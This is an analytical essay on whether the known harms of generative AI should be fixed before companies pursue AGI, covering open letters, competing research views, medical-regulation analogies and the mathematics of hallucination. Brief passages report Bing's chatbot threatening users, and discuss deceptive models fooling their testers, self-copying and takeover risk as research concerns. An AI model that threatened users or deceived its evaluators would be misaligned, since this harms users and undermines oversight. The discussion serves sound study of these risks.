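# Should the known harms of generative AI be solved before pursuing AGI?

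## The dispute and its terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that over 100 experts helped write, reports that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the end of 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These systems also produce confident-sounding falsehoods, and teenagers use them to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Much of the systems' ability comes from training on books and images whose creators never agreed to that use.

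Several generative AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some critics hold the harms-first view, that these companies should first repair what they have already released. The usual reply, the benefits argument, is that AI's gains, above all in medicine and science, justify continuing in the meantime. Its most common example is earlier detection of cancer. Much of the dispute comes from words that the two sides use differently, so it helps to define these words before looking at any evidence.

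### Specialised, frontier and general systems

Nearly all current AI learns from examples. Developers pass data through a network of simple connected units, and when the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of its data, which is mostly text, and nothing at this stage checks whether a sentence is true. Later training teaches the model to answer questions.

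A specialised system learns only one task, such as reading mammograms, while a general-purpose model can do many, such as drafting contracts and debugging programs. Some systems are hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because scientists adapt it to many problems in biology, though most people would call it specialised. Whether AlphaFold's successes are credited to specialised or general-purpose AI therefore depends on the definition used.

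A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in March 2023, but today's frontier models are far more capable.

AGI is the hardest of these terms to define. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that someone else had already used it. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems using tests that psychologists designed for people in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a major weakness. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable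 Intelligence* (2026) rejects this approach because human thinking is not itself general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

This became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the system must work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. The same model can therefore seem far from AGI or very close to it on a single test, depending on the set-up. If Brockman is right, it is already too late to fix the harms "before AGI".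 A workable demand to fix them first would have to name something people can observe, such as a training run above a certain size.

### The letters and statements, 2021 to 2025

The argument over present harms is older than ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked how big language models should get. In about two years, the largest had grown from 340 million adjustable numbers to 1.57 trillion. Bender and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together according to patterns in its training data, without reference to meaning. Whether that description fits later models is disputed, but most of the harms they listed do not depend on it. They expected models to repeat and amplify the abuse and prejudice in their training data, and extremists to use them to fill recruitment forums with text.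 They also argued that readers would trust fluent text that nobody was accountable for. In one case they cited, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that the focus on large language models took time away from other approaches. About 26% of the papers it sampled from three language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT, a single Google model. It recommended that developers collect only as much data as they could document, and that researchers look beyond ever larger models. It did not call for anyone to stop work on AGI.

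Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They feared loss of control over civilisation, as well as propaganda and the automation of jobs. They wanted the labs to use the time to write shared safety rules, and researchers to shift their focus to making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. The first work they cited as evidence of risk was the Stochastic Parrots paper.

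Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, agreed with the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media but dismissed much of the rest as "fearmongering and AI hype". They wrote that the harms were "real and present": companies exploited workers and took data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They charged that the letter addressed none of this. That is an overstatement, since the letter asked for watermarking, new regulators and legal liability for harm that AI causes. But it does not cover data that companies took without consent, or the workers who filter what models produce. Gebru and colleagues wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and make them accountable for what their products generate.

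In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the core of what the field calls existential risk, which also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Signing did not commit them to a pause or any particular policy. The organisers also described it as crucial to address the harms that people already felt.

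*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a July commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, takes a milder harms-first view. It recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on urgent harms now and turn to existential risk later. The recommendation rests largely on the premise that AGI is remote and that progress had slowed. The arrival of GPT-6 Astra fourteen months later undermined that premise, and with it the assurance that there is "plenty of time" to address existential risk, though the case for treating present harms as urgent still holds.

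The most recent of the big appeals, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures. Its press release, which Hardin (2026) reposted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, pairs the ban with a preference for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed, wanted tools that help cure diseases and objected to AI that would "turn us all into slop junkies".

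None of these documents quite demands that AGI work stop until companies have solved the known harms of generative AI. Those who wanted a halt were worried mainly about later, stronger systems, while the critics most concerned with present harms asked for regulation and a change of research effort. The demand to solve known harms before pursuing AGI combines the critics' concern about present harms with the other group's call for a halt.

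### Five harms and what it would mean to solve them

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from wide deployment. The 2026 edition of their report drops copyright, bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, and this leaves a gap for the present dispute. It is useful to distinguish five causes of harm, since a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

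A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 labelled a former member of the European Parliament a terrorist. Lazzaro (2023), in *Generative A.I.’s hallucination problem has companies contemplating*, quotes Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, as saying "This isn't fixable", and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the problem to improve. Both can be right, because an error rate can fall for years without reaching zero. To "solve" hallucination might mean that the model never errs, or that it errs rarely enough for the job, and the second standard is much stricter for a drug dose than for a recipe. A model can also avoid an error by saying it does not know instead of guessing, but then it fails to help. Bengio and colleagues judge that current techniques reduce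 failures, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings need.

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, video or voice of a real person. People use deepfakes for fraud, blackmail and sexual humiliation. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. They also warn that most evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and victims often stay silent, so nobody knows the true scale. Because the model is doing what its user wants, greater accuracy would not solve the problem, and greater realism makes it worse. Labels help only a little. In one experiment, they raised the share of AI-made videos that viewers recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%. Sexual images of children do harm even when every viewer knows they are synthetic. Deliberate misinformation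 is similar in that the intent lies with a person. For such harms, "solved" can only mean what it means for forgery or fraud, which safeguards and law enforcement limit but never eliminate.

Low-quality content, or slop, is material that people produce in bulk using AI, with little care for accuracy or worth. One dull article hurts hardly anyone, but thousands of them can bury everything else in a search result or an inbox, even if each is true and lawful. Lazzaro was already complaining of an internet full of junk in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. Whoever runs the channel can do much to remedy this by ranking or filtering submissions, or by charging for them. A better model may improve the quality of each item but still add to the volume.

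Copyright differs in its timing. If a company trained a model on books without permission, any wrong was complete before anyone used the model. The comedian Sarah Silverman and the picture agency Getty were among the first to sue, in 2023. A licence, a payment or a court ruling might settle such a claim, but improving the model's behaviour would not.

The last cause is output that injures someone directly, such as racist abuse, or encouragement of a user who is thinking of self-harm. Such output need not be false or intended. Developers can train models to avoid it and can filter what gets through, but they first have to decide what counts as harmful. Bender and colleagues noted that men and women differ significantly in what they regard as sexual harassment online, so any automatic filter will reflect some people's judgments over others'. The problem is therefore partly technical and partly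 a disagreement among people that engineering cannot resolve.

Real cases involve a mix of these causes. In the Palestinian man's case, the software made an error and police harmed him by acting on it.

### Four demands

People who say that present harms should come first may be asking for quite different things.

The strictest demand is a halt to AGI work until developers have solved the harms. The pause in the 2023 letter could have ended after six months, but this halt would end only when someone decided that the harms were solved, so its length depends on what "solved" means. If Bender is right, requiring no hallucinations at all would make the halt permanent. Requiring that nobody ever make a deepfake would also make it permanent, for a reason that has little to do with AI research. Someone would also have to decide which research counts as AGI work, since one training run can both improve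 a coding assistant and bring AGI closer.

A lab can move money and staff by degrees. It could shift a tenth of its researchers to reliability, for example, while the rest go on building larger models. Bender and colleagues asked for this kind of shift in 2021, and the signatories of the pause letter did too, in a sense. The benefit depends on the harm. Money can buy licences and researchers can improve filters, but neither removes a blackmailer's motive.

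Gebru and colleagues focused mainly on public attention. They called it dangerous to be distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Their argument assumes that attention is scarce, so that each headline about extinction displaces one about exploited workers. The Center for AI Safety asked the public to worry about both, which assumes that attention to one need not reduce attention to the other.

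The remaining demand is to block the release of each product until it meets a standard. Gebru and colleagues come close to this when they place the burden of making tools safe on the companies that build and deploy them. A release standard would not restrict research, so it is almost the opposite of the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wanted to stop the training of larger models and was not asking for a ban on systems already on the market. A person can consistently support one demand without the other. A release standard would not cover a model that a company uses only in-house, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it run), nobody can recall them.

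The benefits argument applies mainly to the halt. A rule that keeps a faulty image generator off the market, for example, doesn't stop hospitals from using cancer tests.

### The questions of fact

The dispute is partly about how to weigh a harm that people suffer today against a larger one that may never happen, which is a philosophical question that measurement cannot settle. Several other points depend on facts, and the evidence for each has a weakness.

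- Can developers eliminate the harms, or only reduce them? For hallucination, mathematical proofs can show what is impossible under stated assumptions, though not how often a real model will err. For misuse and copyright, the best material is case reports, which show what companies did once a harm came to light but are a poor guide to how common it is.
- Does work towards AGI make the harms better or worse? Benchmark tests allow a comparison of weaker and stronger models on the same questions. Counts from everyday use are needed as well, because a model with half the error rate and ten times the users produces five times as many errors.
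- Do the benefits people cite require AGI? Clinical trials can establish whether a specialised system finds cancers that doctors miss. Whether general-purpose models add anything to that takes a direct comparison of the two.
- Does talk of AGI crowd out concern for present harms? Surveys and survey experiments bear on this, with the usual doubt about whether what people tell a pollster predicts what they or their governments will do.
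- What would a delay gain, and what would it cost? Nobody can run the experiment, so the evidence comes from economic models, and their answers depend heavily on the chance of catastrophe and the rate of medical progress that the modeller puts in.

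## The arguments for and against putting present harms first

Spelled out, the harms-first argument runs roughly like this:

1. Generative AI does real harm, much of it to people who never chose the risk.
2. The companies that cause the harm could reduce it.
3. Work on AGI adds to the harm, or takes away resources that could reduce it.
4. The benefits of AGI are speculative.
5. Therefore AI companies should deal with the harm before they build more general systems.

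The four premises are mostly claims of fact, but the conclusion also needs a moral principle, roughly that nobody may keep imposing a real harm on people who never agreed to it for the sake of a benefit that may not arrive. People who weigh harms against benefits will reject that principle whenever the expected benefit is large enough, while people who think in terms of rights may hold that even a certain benefit would not excuse the harm. The uncertainty of AGI's benefits therefore matters mainly to people who are willing to trade harms for benefits.

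### Testing the premises

Few people dispute that the harms are real. Disconnect's *Generative AI Is a Societal Disaster* points to the women and girls targeted with "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on a list of AI risks. On average, they rated the severity of false or misleading information at 3.44 out of 5 and gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm. These figures are opinions rather than counts, but they make present harms hard to dismiss as trivial.

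Victims differ in whether they chose the risk. A woman in a deepfake didn't choose it, and neither did a novelist whose book went into a training set. A lawyer who pastes a chatbot's invented case into a court filing did choose to use the chatbot, though the client probably didn't.

Companies can reduce some of the harm, but responsibility is often shared. A developer can make an image generator refuse to undress people, while the user who requests the image also causes the harm and may switch to another tool. Existing safeguards are inconsistent too. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, studied chatbots around regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. Safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably protect regional candidates, according to *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025).

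O'Hara and Hall (2026) argue in *Pollucination* that pursuing AGI makes present harms worse in two ways. It increases demand for training data, so developers are likely to train new models on the output of earlier ones, errors included. They also think the race to AGI makes safety seem less important to the companies in it. If the data pollution is serious, newer models should make more errors unless developers filter their data well, and benchmark tests can measure whether they do.

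Pursuing AGI also competes with work on present harms for money, staff and computing power. A chip that is training a larger model can't run a deepfake detector at the same time, but it wouldn't necessarily run one if the training stopped. Investors who back a lab because they expect AGI might put their money elsewhere if the lab stopped pursuing it.

As for the benefits, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large AI companies, complained in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down the climate harm from data centres by arguing that people are badly organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. AI Now objects that nobody has explained how AGI would do it. It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches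 was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey predates GPT-6 Astra by eighteen months, so it is weak evidence now. The objection about missing explanations holds up better. Still, an unproven benefit can be worth pursuing if it is large and likely enough, and if no narrower system could provide it.

### Dropping AGI as the goal

Some researchers criticise the pursuit of AGI without ranking harms. In a February 2025 position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues want their field to give up AGI as its guiding goal. They think the idea of AGI aggravates six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals.

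Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Huang's and Brockman's announcements of September 2026 fit this description. Vague terms also encourage bad science. The paper cites researchers who saw "imagination" in a model that linked objects to their visual context, without asking whether this resembled human imagination. Another trap, presuming value-neutrality, means treating a choice of values as a technical matter. Even a mathematical formula for "universal intelligence" depends on a judgment about which abilities are desirable, much as a definition of health does.

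In a goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives. Deep learning took off in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to be good at parallel processing. Researchers now pursue top benchmark scores for money and reputation, although the scores are a poor guide to real-world performance.

Generality debt is named after technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves by postponing repairs. Developers take on generality debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. An engineer can test a pump under the conditions it will face, but nobody can list the conditions a system will face if its makers advertise it as able to act in any environment.

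The remaining trap is that most people have no say in setting the goal. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to consider AGI achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The communities that AGI is supposed to serve had no part in choosing that definition.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals, with computing power spread more evenly among them and more communities and disciplines helping to choose them. They admit they can't rule out the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough, but they think the term is now too hyped for a careful definition to fix the problem.

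Their case rests on examples and doesn't compare labs that pursue AGI with labs that don't, so it is unclear how much of the bad science comes from pursuing AGI. They also don't ask anyone to stop building larger models, so a lab could drop the word "AGI", adopt many specific goals and still train the same system.

### The Distraction Argument

A more common complaint is that talk of extinction and superintelligence distracts from present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the Distraction Argument and describe its result as "deferred justice", meaning that fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. They also describe a complaint from the other side, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

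*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how a focus on existential risk could draw attention away from present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and funders and academics can work on only so many problems. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so one frightening topic can crowd out the rest. Rules written for superintelligence may also fit present problems badly. Limits on publishing models and datasets, for example, might make sense against a rogue AI but could obstruct efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies.

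Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that the reverse is not true. This is the weakest step in their argument. If attention is finite, time spent on deepfakes is also time not spent on preventing extinction. Their claim holds only if work on present harms also prevents later ones, which they believe but do not demonstrate.

Their essay also doesn't support a halt. They ask why people who take the danger seriously don't stop all AI research, and they suspect that most researchers would refuse. They consider a halt an absurd conclusion, and they count that against the worry about extinction. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, which builds frontier models, so their view of a halt is perhaps to be expected.

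Loi and colleagues set out AlgorithmWatch's position in September 2025. They take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus and object to treating its arrival as inevitable. They mainly argue against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If a trillion people could live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. By longtermist reasoning, this would matter more than any programme against deepfakes.

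Loi and colleagues distrust the estimated probability of catastrophe because it comes from polling experts about something that has never happened. They also distrust the method, because dignity and rights can't be multiplied by a number of people. For these reasons, they think work on near-term and long-term risks is compatible in theory but conflicts in practice, where "one framework is designed to override the other". They add that rights violations could themselves lead to catastrophe by eroding democracy until governments can no longer coordinate against a serious threat. They suspect that such routes to catastrophe are neglected, but concede that this still needs empirical research.

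This is a fair criticism of longtermists, but many people who worry about extinction don't need distant generations to make their case. A 5% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 400 million expected deaths. The dispute is then about whether 5% is a reasonable figure, which is a very difficult question of fact. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states that doubts about the leading arguments for existential risk from AI may make other causes relatively more attractive. But the same doubts also remove one of the main reasons for stopping AGI work. A sceptic about AGI can consistently want more attention for present harms, but then has to justify a halt by those harms alone.

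*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the Distraction Argument from media versions. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. It also leads companies to frame public discussion around the future and politicians to focus their laws on it. If all this happens, the argument goes, such talk distracts from today's harms.

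For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of existential risk does. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company took the feature offline and didn't try to shift attention to superintelligence. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Even if all four effects occurred, they wouldn't necessarily distract people from present harms, because attention to one risk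 can raise attention to others.

The paper concedes that some trade-offs are likely. A person worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data first, while a person worried about extinction might think that useless. The concession matters because many critics claim only "some" distraction. The paper's evidence is also thin in places. One governor's decisions are weak evidence about other governments, and ChatGPT's success doesn't rule out that talk of superintelligence also contributed. One of the paper's contributors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Surveys and experiments are a better way to find out whether the distraction occurs.

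The Distraction Argument is about talk of extinction. Refuting it does not refute the claim that building AGI draws resources away from work on present harms, because a company could stop mentioning extinction and still spend its whole budget on AGI.

### Are the two concerns compatible?

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, argue that AI's critics should borrow from ordinary risk management, in which managers consider all the risks together and put effort into each in proportion to its size. They use the example of a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year and also plan for when its carbon-heavy business is no longer viable. Its directors would be foolish to argue about which is the real problem.

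Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms, and AI safety, which mostly studies risks from more capable systems. They found shared concerns about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Yet a language model, whose work the researchers partly checked, classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mostly set the two concerns side by side, 59 tried to join them and 32 attacked the other side. Roytburg and Miller found a similar split across 6,442 papers, where 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Neither result proves that the fields are in conflict, since a paper on biased face recognition need not discuss runaway AI.

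Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) give the best answer to the compatibility reply in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. They distinguish harm caused by incompetence, such as a model repeating a falsehood, from harm caused by a highly competent system pursuing the wrong goal. Training a model to hallucinate less reduces the first kind of harm, but it may also make the model more competent and more aware of its own situation, both of which could help a deceptive model fool its testers. Someone who fears an AI takeover might therefore oppose a fix that a harms-first critic wants, unless it came with specific countermeasures.

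Jha and colleagues grant that some work helps both sides, such as filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models. But an auditor who checks whether a model can copy itself learns nothing about whether it discriminates. They leave to future research how often fixing hallucination makes a model better at scheming, so the conflict is plausible but its size is unknown.

### Shared causes

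Brauner and Chan, who helped to organise the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, respond in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) to the charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. They argue that present and future harms have the same roots. One is that developers do not know how to make systems reliably behave as intended. For example, an American health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its software used past spending as a measure of need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the software discriminated against them. The other roots are competition and weak accountability. Microsoft, for example, rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users.

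Brauner and Chan therefore propose four remedies: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and a shift of funding from making AI smarter to making it safer. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the openparliament.ca record, Miotti said the underlying problem was the same, that it should not be "one or the other", and that existing law and liability should deal with current harms.

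Experts treat haste as a serious problem in itself. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they rated competition among developers 3.49 for severity, about the same as false information, and gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm.

A harms-first critic can answer that common causes explain only some of the harms. When a company copies books without permission, its software is usually working as intended, and competitive pressure doesn't explain why someone uses a deepfake for blackmail. The common-causes argument also supports slowing down, which is awkward for anyone who wants to press on with AGI. If haste produces both insulting chatbots and uncontrollable superintelligence, less haste would help with both. The argument therefore works much better against the claim that extinction is a distraction than against the claim that AGI can wait.

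### Do the repairs need better models?

Building more capable models may be the way to fix the faults of current ones. If a system invents facts because it reasons poorly or knows too little, a ban on more capable systems would preserve the fault that prompted it. Jha and colleagues in effect accept this link between capability and accuracy when they treat less hallucination as a gain in competence.

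But more capable models are not always more accurate. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, models trained to reason at length, hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. Developers can also make a model more accurate without making it more general. They can improve a medical assistant, for example, without teaching it to write films. Greater accuracy also would not address deepfakes or copyright.

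### Successors and the example of medicine

Defenders of AGI work can also appeal to history. Manufacturers brought out faster cars while the old ones were still killing people, and programmers wrote new operating systems while the old ones still crashed. No general technology was perfect before someone began on its successor, so defenders can argue that AI doesn't have to be either. One answer is that some of those people should have been more careful, so what they did doesn't justify doing the same with AI.

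Medicines are the better example, because a company must produce evidence that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The AI Now Institute (2024) credits the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with replacing snake oil with rigorously tested drugs. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If AI companies needed approval to sell their models, they might also learn much more about why the models fail.

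In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, made this comparison himself. He said future AIs that might create vulnerabilities should come out only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Enterprise DNA, which was relaying a Bloomberg report. The executive order that followed in June was much weaker. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

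*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, objects that AI models are not drugs. The difference matters because a drug has a stated use and a dose, so a trial can measure whether it works for that use. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses to test, a problem that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call generality debt. The problem is smaller for specialised systems, and the FDA had approved over 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). That report favours an approval regime for frontier models, but says regulators need significant preparatory work before one could be effective.

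The comparison with medicine also supports a standard for release rather than a halt to development, since companies keep looking for new drugs in the meantime. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* complains that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and 50 in 2024, about as many as a decade ago, although companies are testing far more. The piece blames bureaucracy, but whatever the cause, the figures show that research can grow even when release is strictly controlled. Companies do not have to eliminate the side effects of existing drugs before starting on new ones. Approval also does not mean that a drug is harmless, because regulators accept serious side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill.

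In one respect, the comparison with medicine suggests a stricter rule for AI. People who join a drug trial agree to the risk, and most side effects fall on the person who takes the drug. Generative AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk or used the product, such as a girl depicted in a fake nude.

### What "solved" could mean

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks what "safe" means in the phrase "proven safe", who defines it and how long the proof takes. It adds that delay also does harm, such as the loss of lives that faster diagnosis would have saved. The same questions apply to the word "solved" in the demand that present harms be solved first, and whether that demand is reasonable depends largely on the answers.

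If "solved" means zero harm, work on AGI could never resume, because deepfakes alone could never be eliminated entirely. We don't hold surgeons or car makers to this standard, and a critic who insists on it for AI is in effect asking for a ban on pursuing AGI. There may be good arguments for such a ban, but they would have to be based on the dangers of AGI rather than the faults of chatbots.

Another possible standard is that AI should do no worse than a person. This suits tasks that people already perform, such as summarising a patient's notes, and researchers can test it. They would judge each task separately, and for some the demand to wait might already be satisfied. The result depends on the comparison, however. A chatbot may give worse advice than a good doctor but better advice than the internet search that a patient without a doctor would otherwise rely on. One model used in ten thousand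 clinics can also make the same mistake in all of them, whereas ten thousand doctors make different mistakes. The standard doesn't work for deliberate abuse, where the relevant measure is how much more damage a forger can do with the tool than without it.

The most forgiving standard is to tolerate a certain level of harm and compensate the people who suffer it. Sætra and Danaher list four ways an organisation can respond to a risk: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. They warn that transfer is a good option for corporations but not for society. Society can respond with insurance, which pools losses, or liability law, which makes whoever caused them pay. Authors could receive licence fees, and a business that lost money through a chatbot's false statement could recover it. Under this standard, a company could pursue AGI as soon as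 a working claims system existed, which governments could set up in a matter of years.

Even with insurance, compensation has limits. A victim can't collect from an anonymous blackmailer, and a payment doesn't take a picture off the internet. For those who think in terms of rights, as Loi and colleagues do, paying for a violation doesn't make it acceptable. These cases need prohibitions and working safeguards, whether or not companies pursue AGI. For other harms, liability has a practical advantage over a halt. It would force a company to slow down if its products caused more damage than it could pay for, without an official first having to decide what counts as AGI.

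## What mathematics says about eliminating hallucination

Hallucination suits mathematical study better than the other harms because researchers can define an error precisely. Some have proved that no model could answer every question correctly. Others have studied why models state falsehoods when they could admit ignorance, and they think developers could prevent much of this. The two conclusions are compatible because a model can avoid falsehoods without knowing everything if it declines to answer when it is unsure.

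*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, is the most useful account of where the errors come from. It sets out the full argument, and Nature published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI has an interest in the conclusion that hallucination is fixable, but anyone can check the proofs.

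### How pretraining produces errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text by giving each possible word a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole statement. A pretrained model is in effect an enormous list of statements, each with a probability, and generating text means drawing from that list. Training adjusts the probabilities to match real text as closely as possible.

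Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors. A model could then avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from its data, but it would not match real language well. A model that matched real language perfectly would also make no errors, but training it would take an impossible amount of data. The important question is therefore how a model behaves when it matches real language well but imperfectly.

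They answer this by way of an easier task. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements drawn from real text and half are false ones picked at random. The model's probabilities can be used to mark each item: anything above a certain threshold counts as valid, and anything else as false. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly on this quiz must also generate errors:

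err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- m is the share of quiz items that it marks wrongly.
- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, including "I don't know".
- |E| is the number of plausible statements that are false. The threshold in the quiz is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of real text that the model rates above the threshold and the share of its own output that it rates above the threshold.

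The proof covers two ways of marking an item wrongly. In one, the model rates a false statement above the threshold. That statement appears on the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate in generated text as to the error rate on the quiz, which is one source of the 2 in the formula.

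The other mistake is to rate a valid statement below the threshold. If such statements make up 30% of real text, they make up 15% of the quiz, because half the quiz is real text. In a well-calibrated model, statements rated below the threshold also make up about 30% of the output. Each valid one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for only a small share of the output, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 30% must be false.

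For example, if a person never appears in the training data, nothing distinguishes their correct birthday from the wrong dates, so the model can do no better than chance on the quiz, and m is about 1/2. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ is also small, the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes it to correct the error. Later training can undo this. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. The formula therefore explains how errors arise but does not set a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

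### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete result for arbitrary facts, which no pattern can predict. The result is based on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

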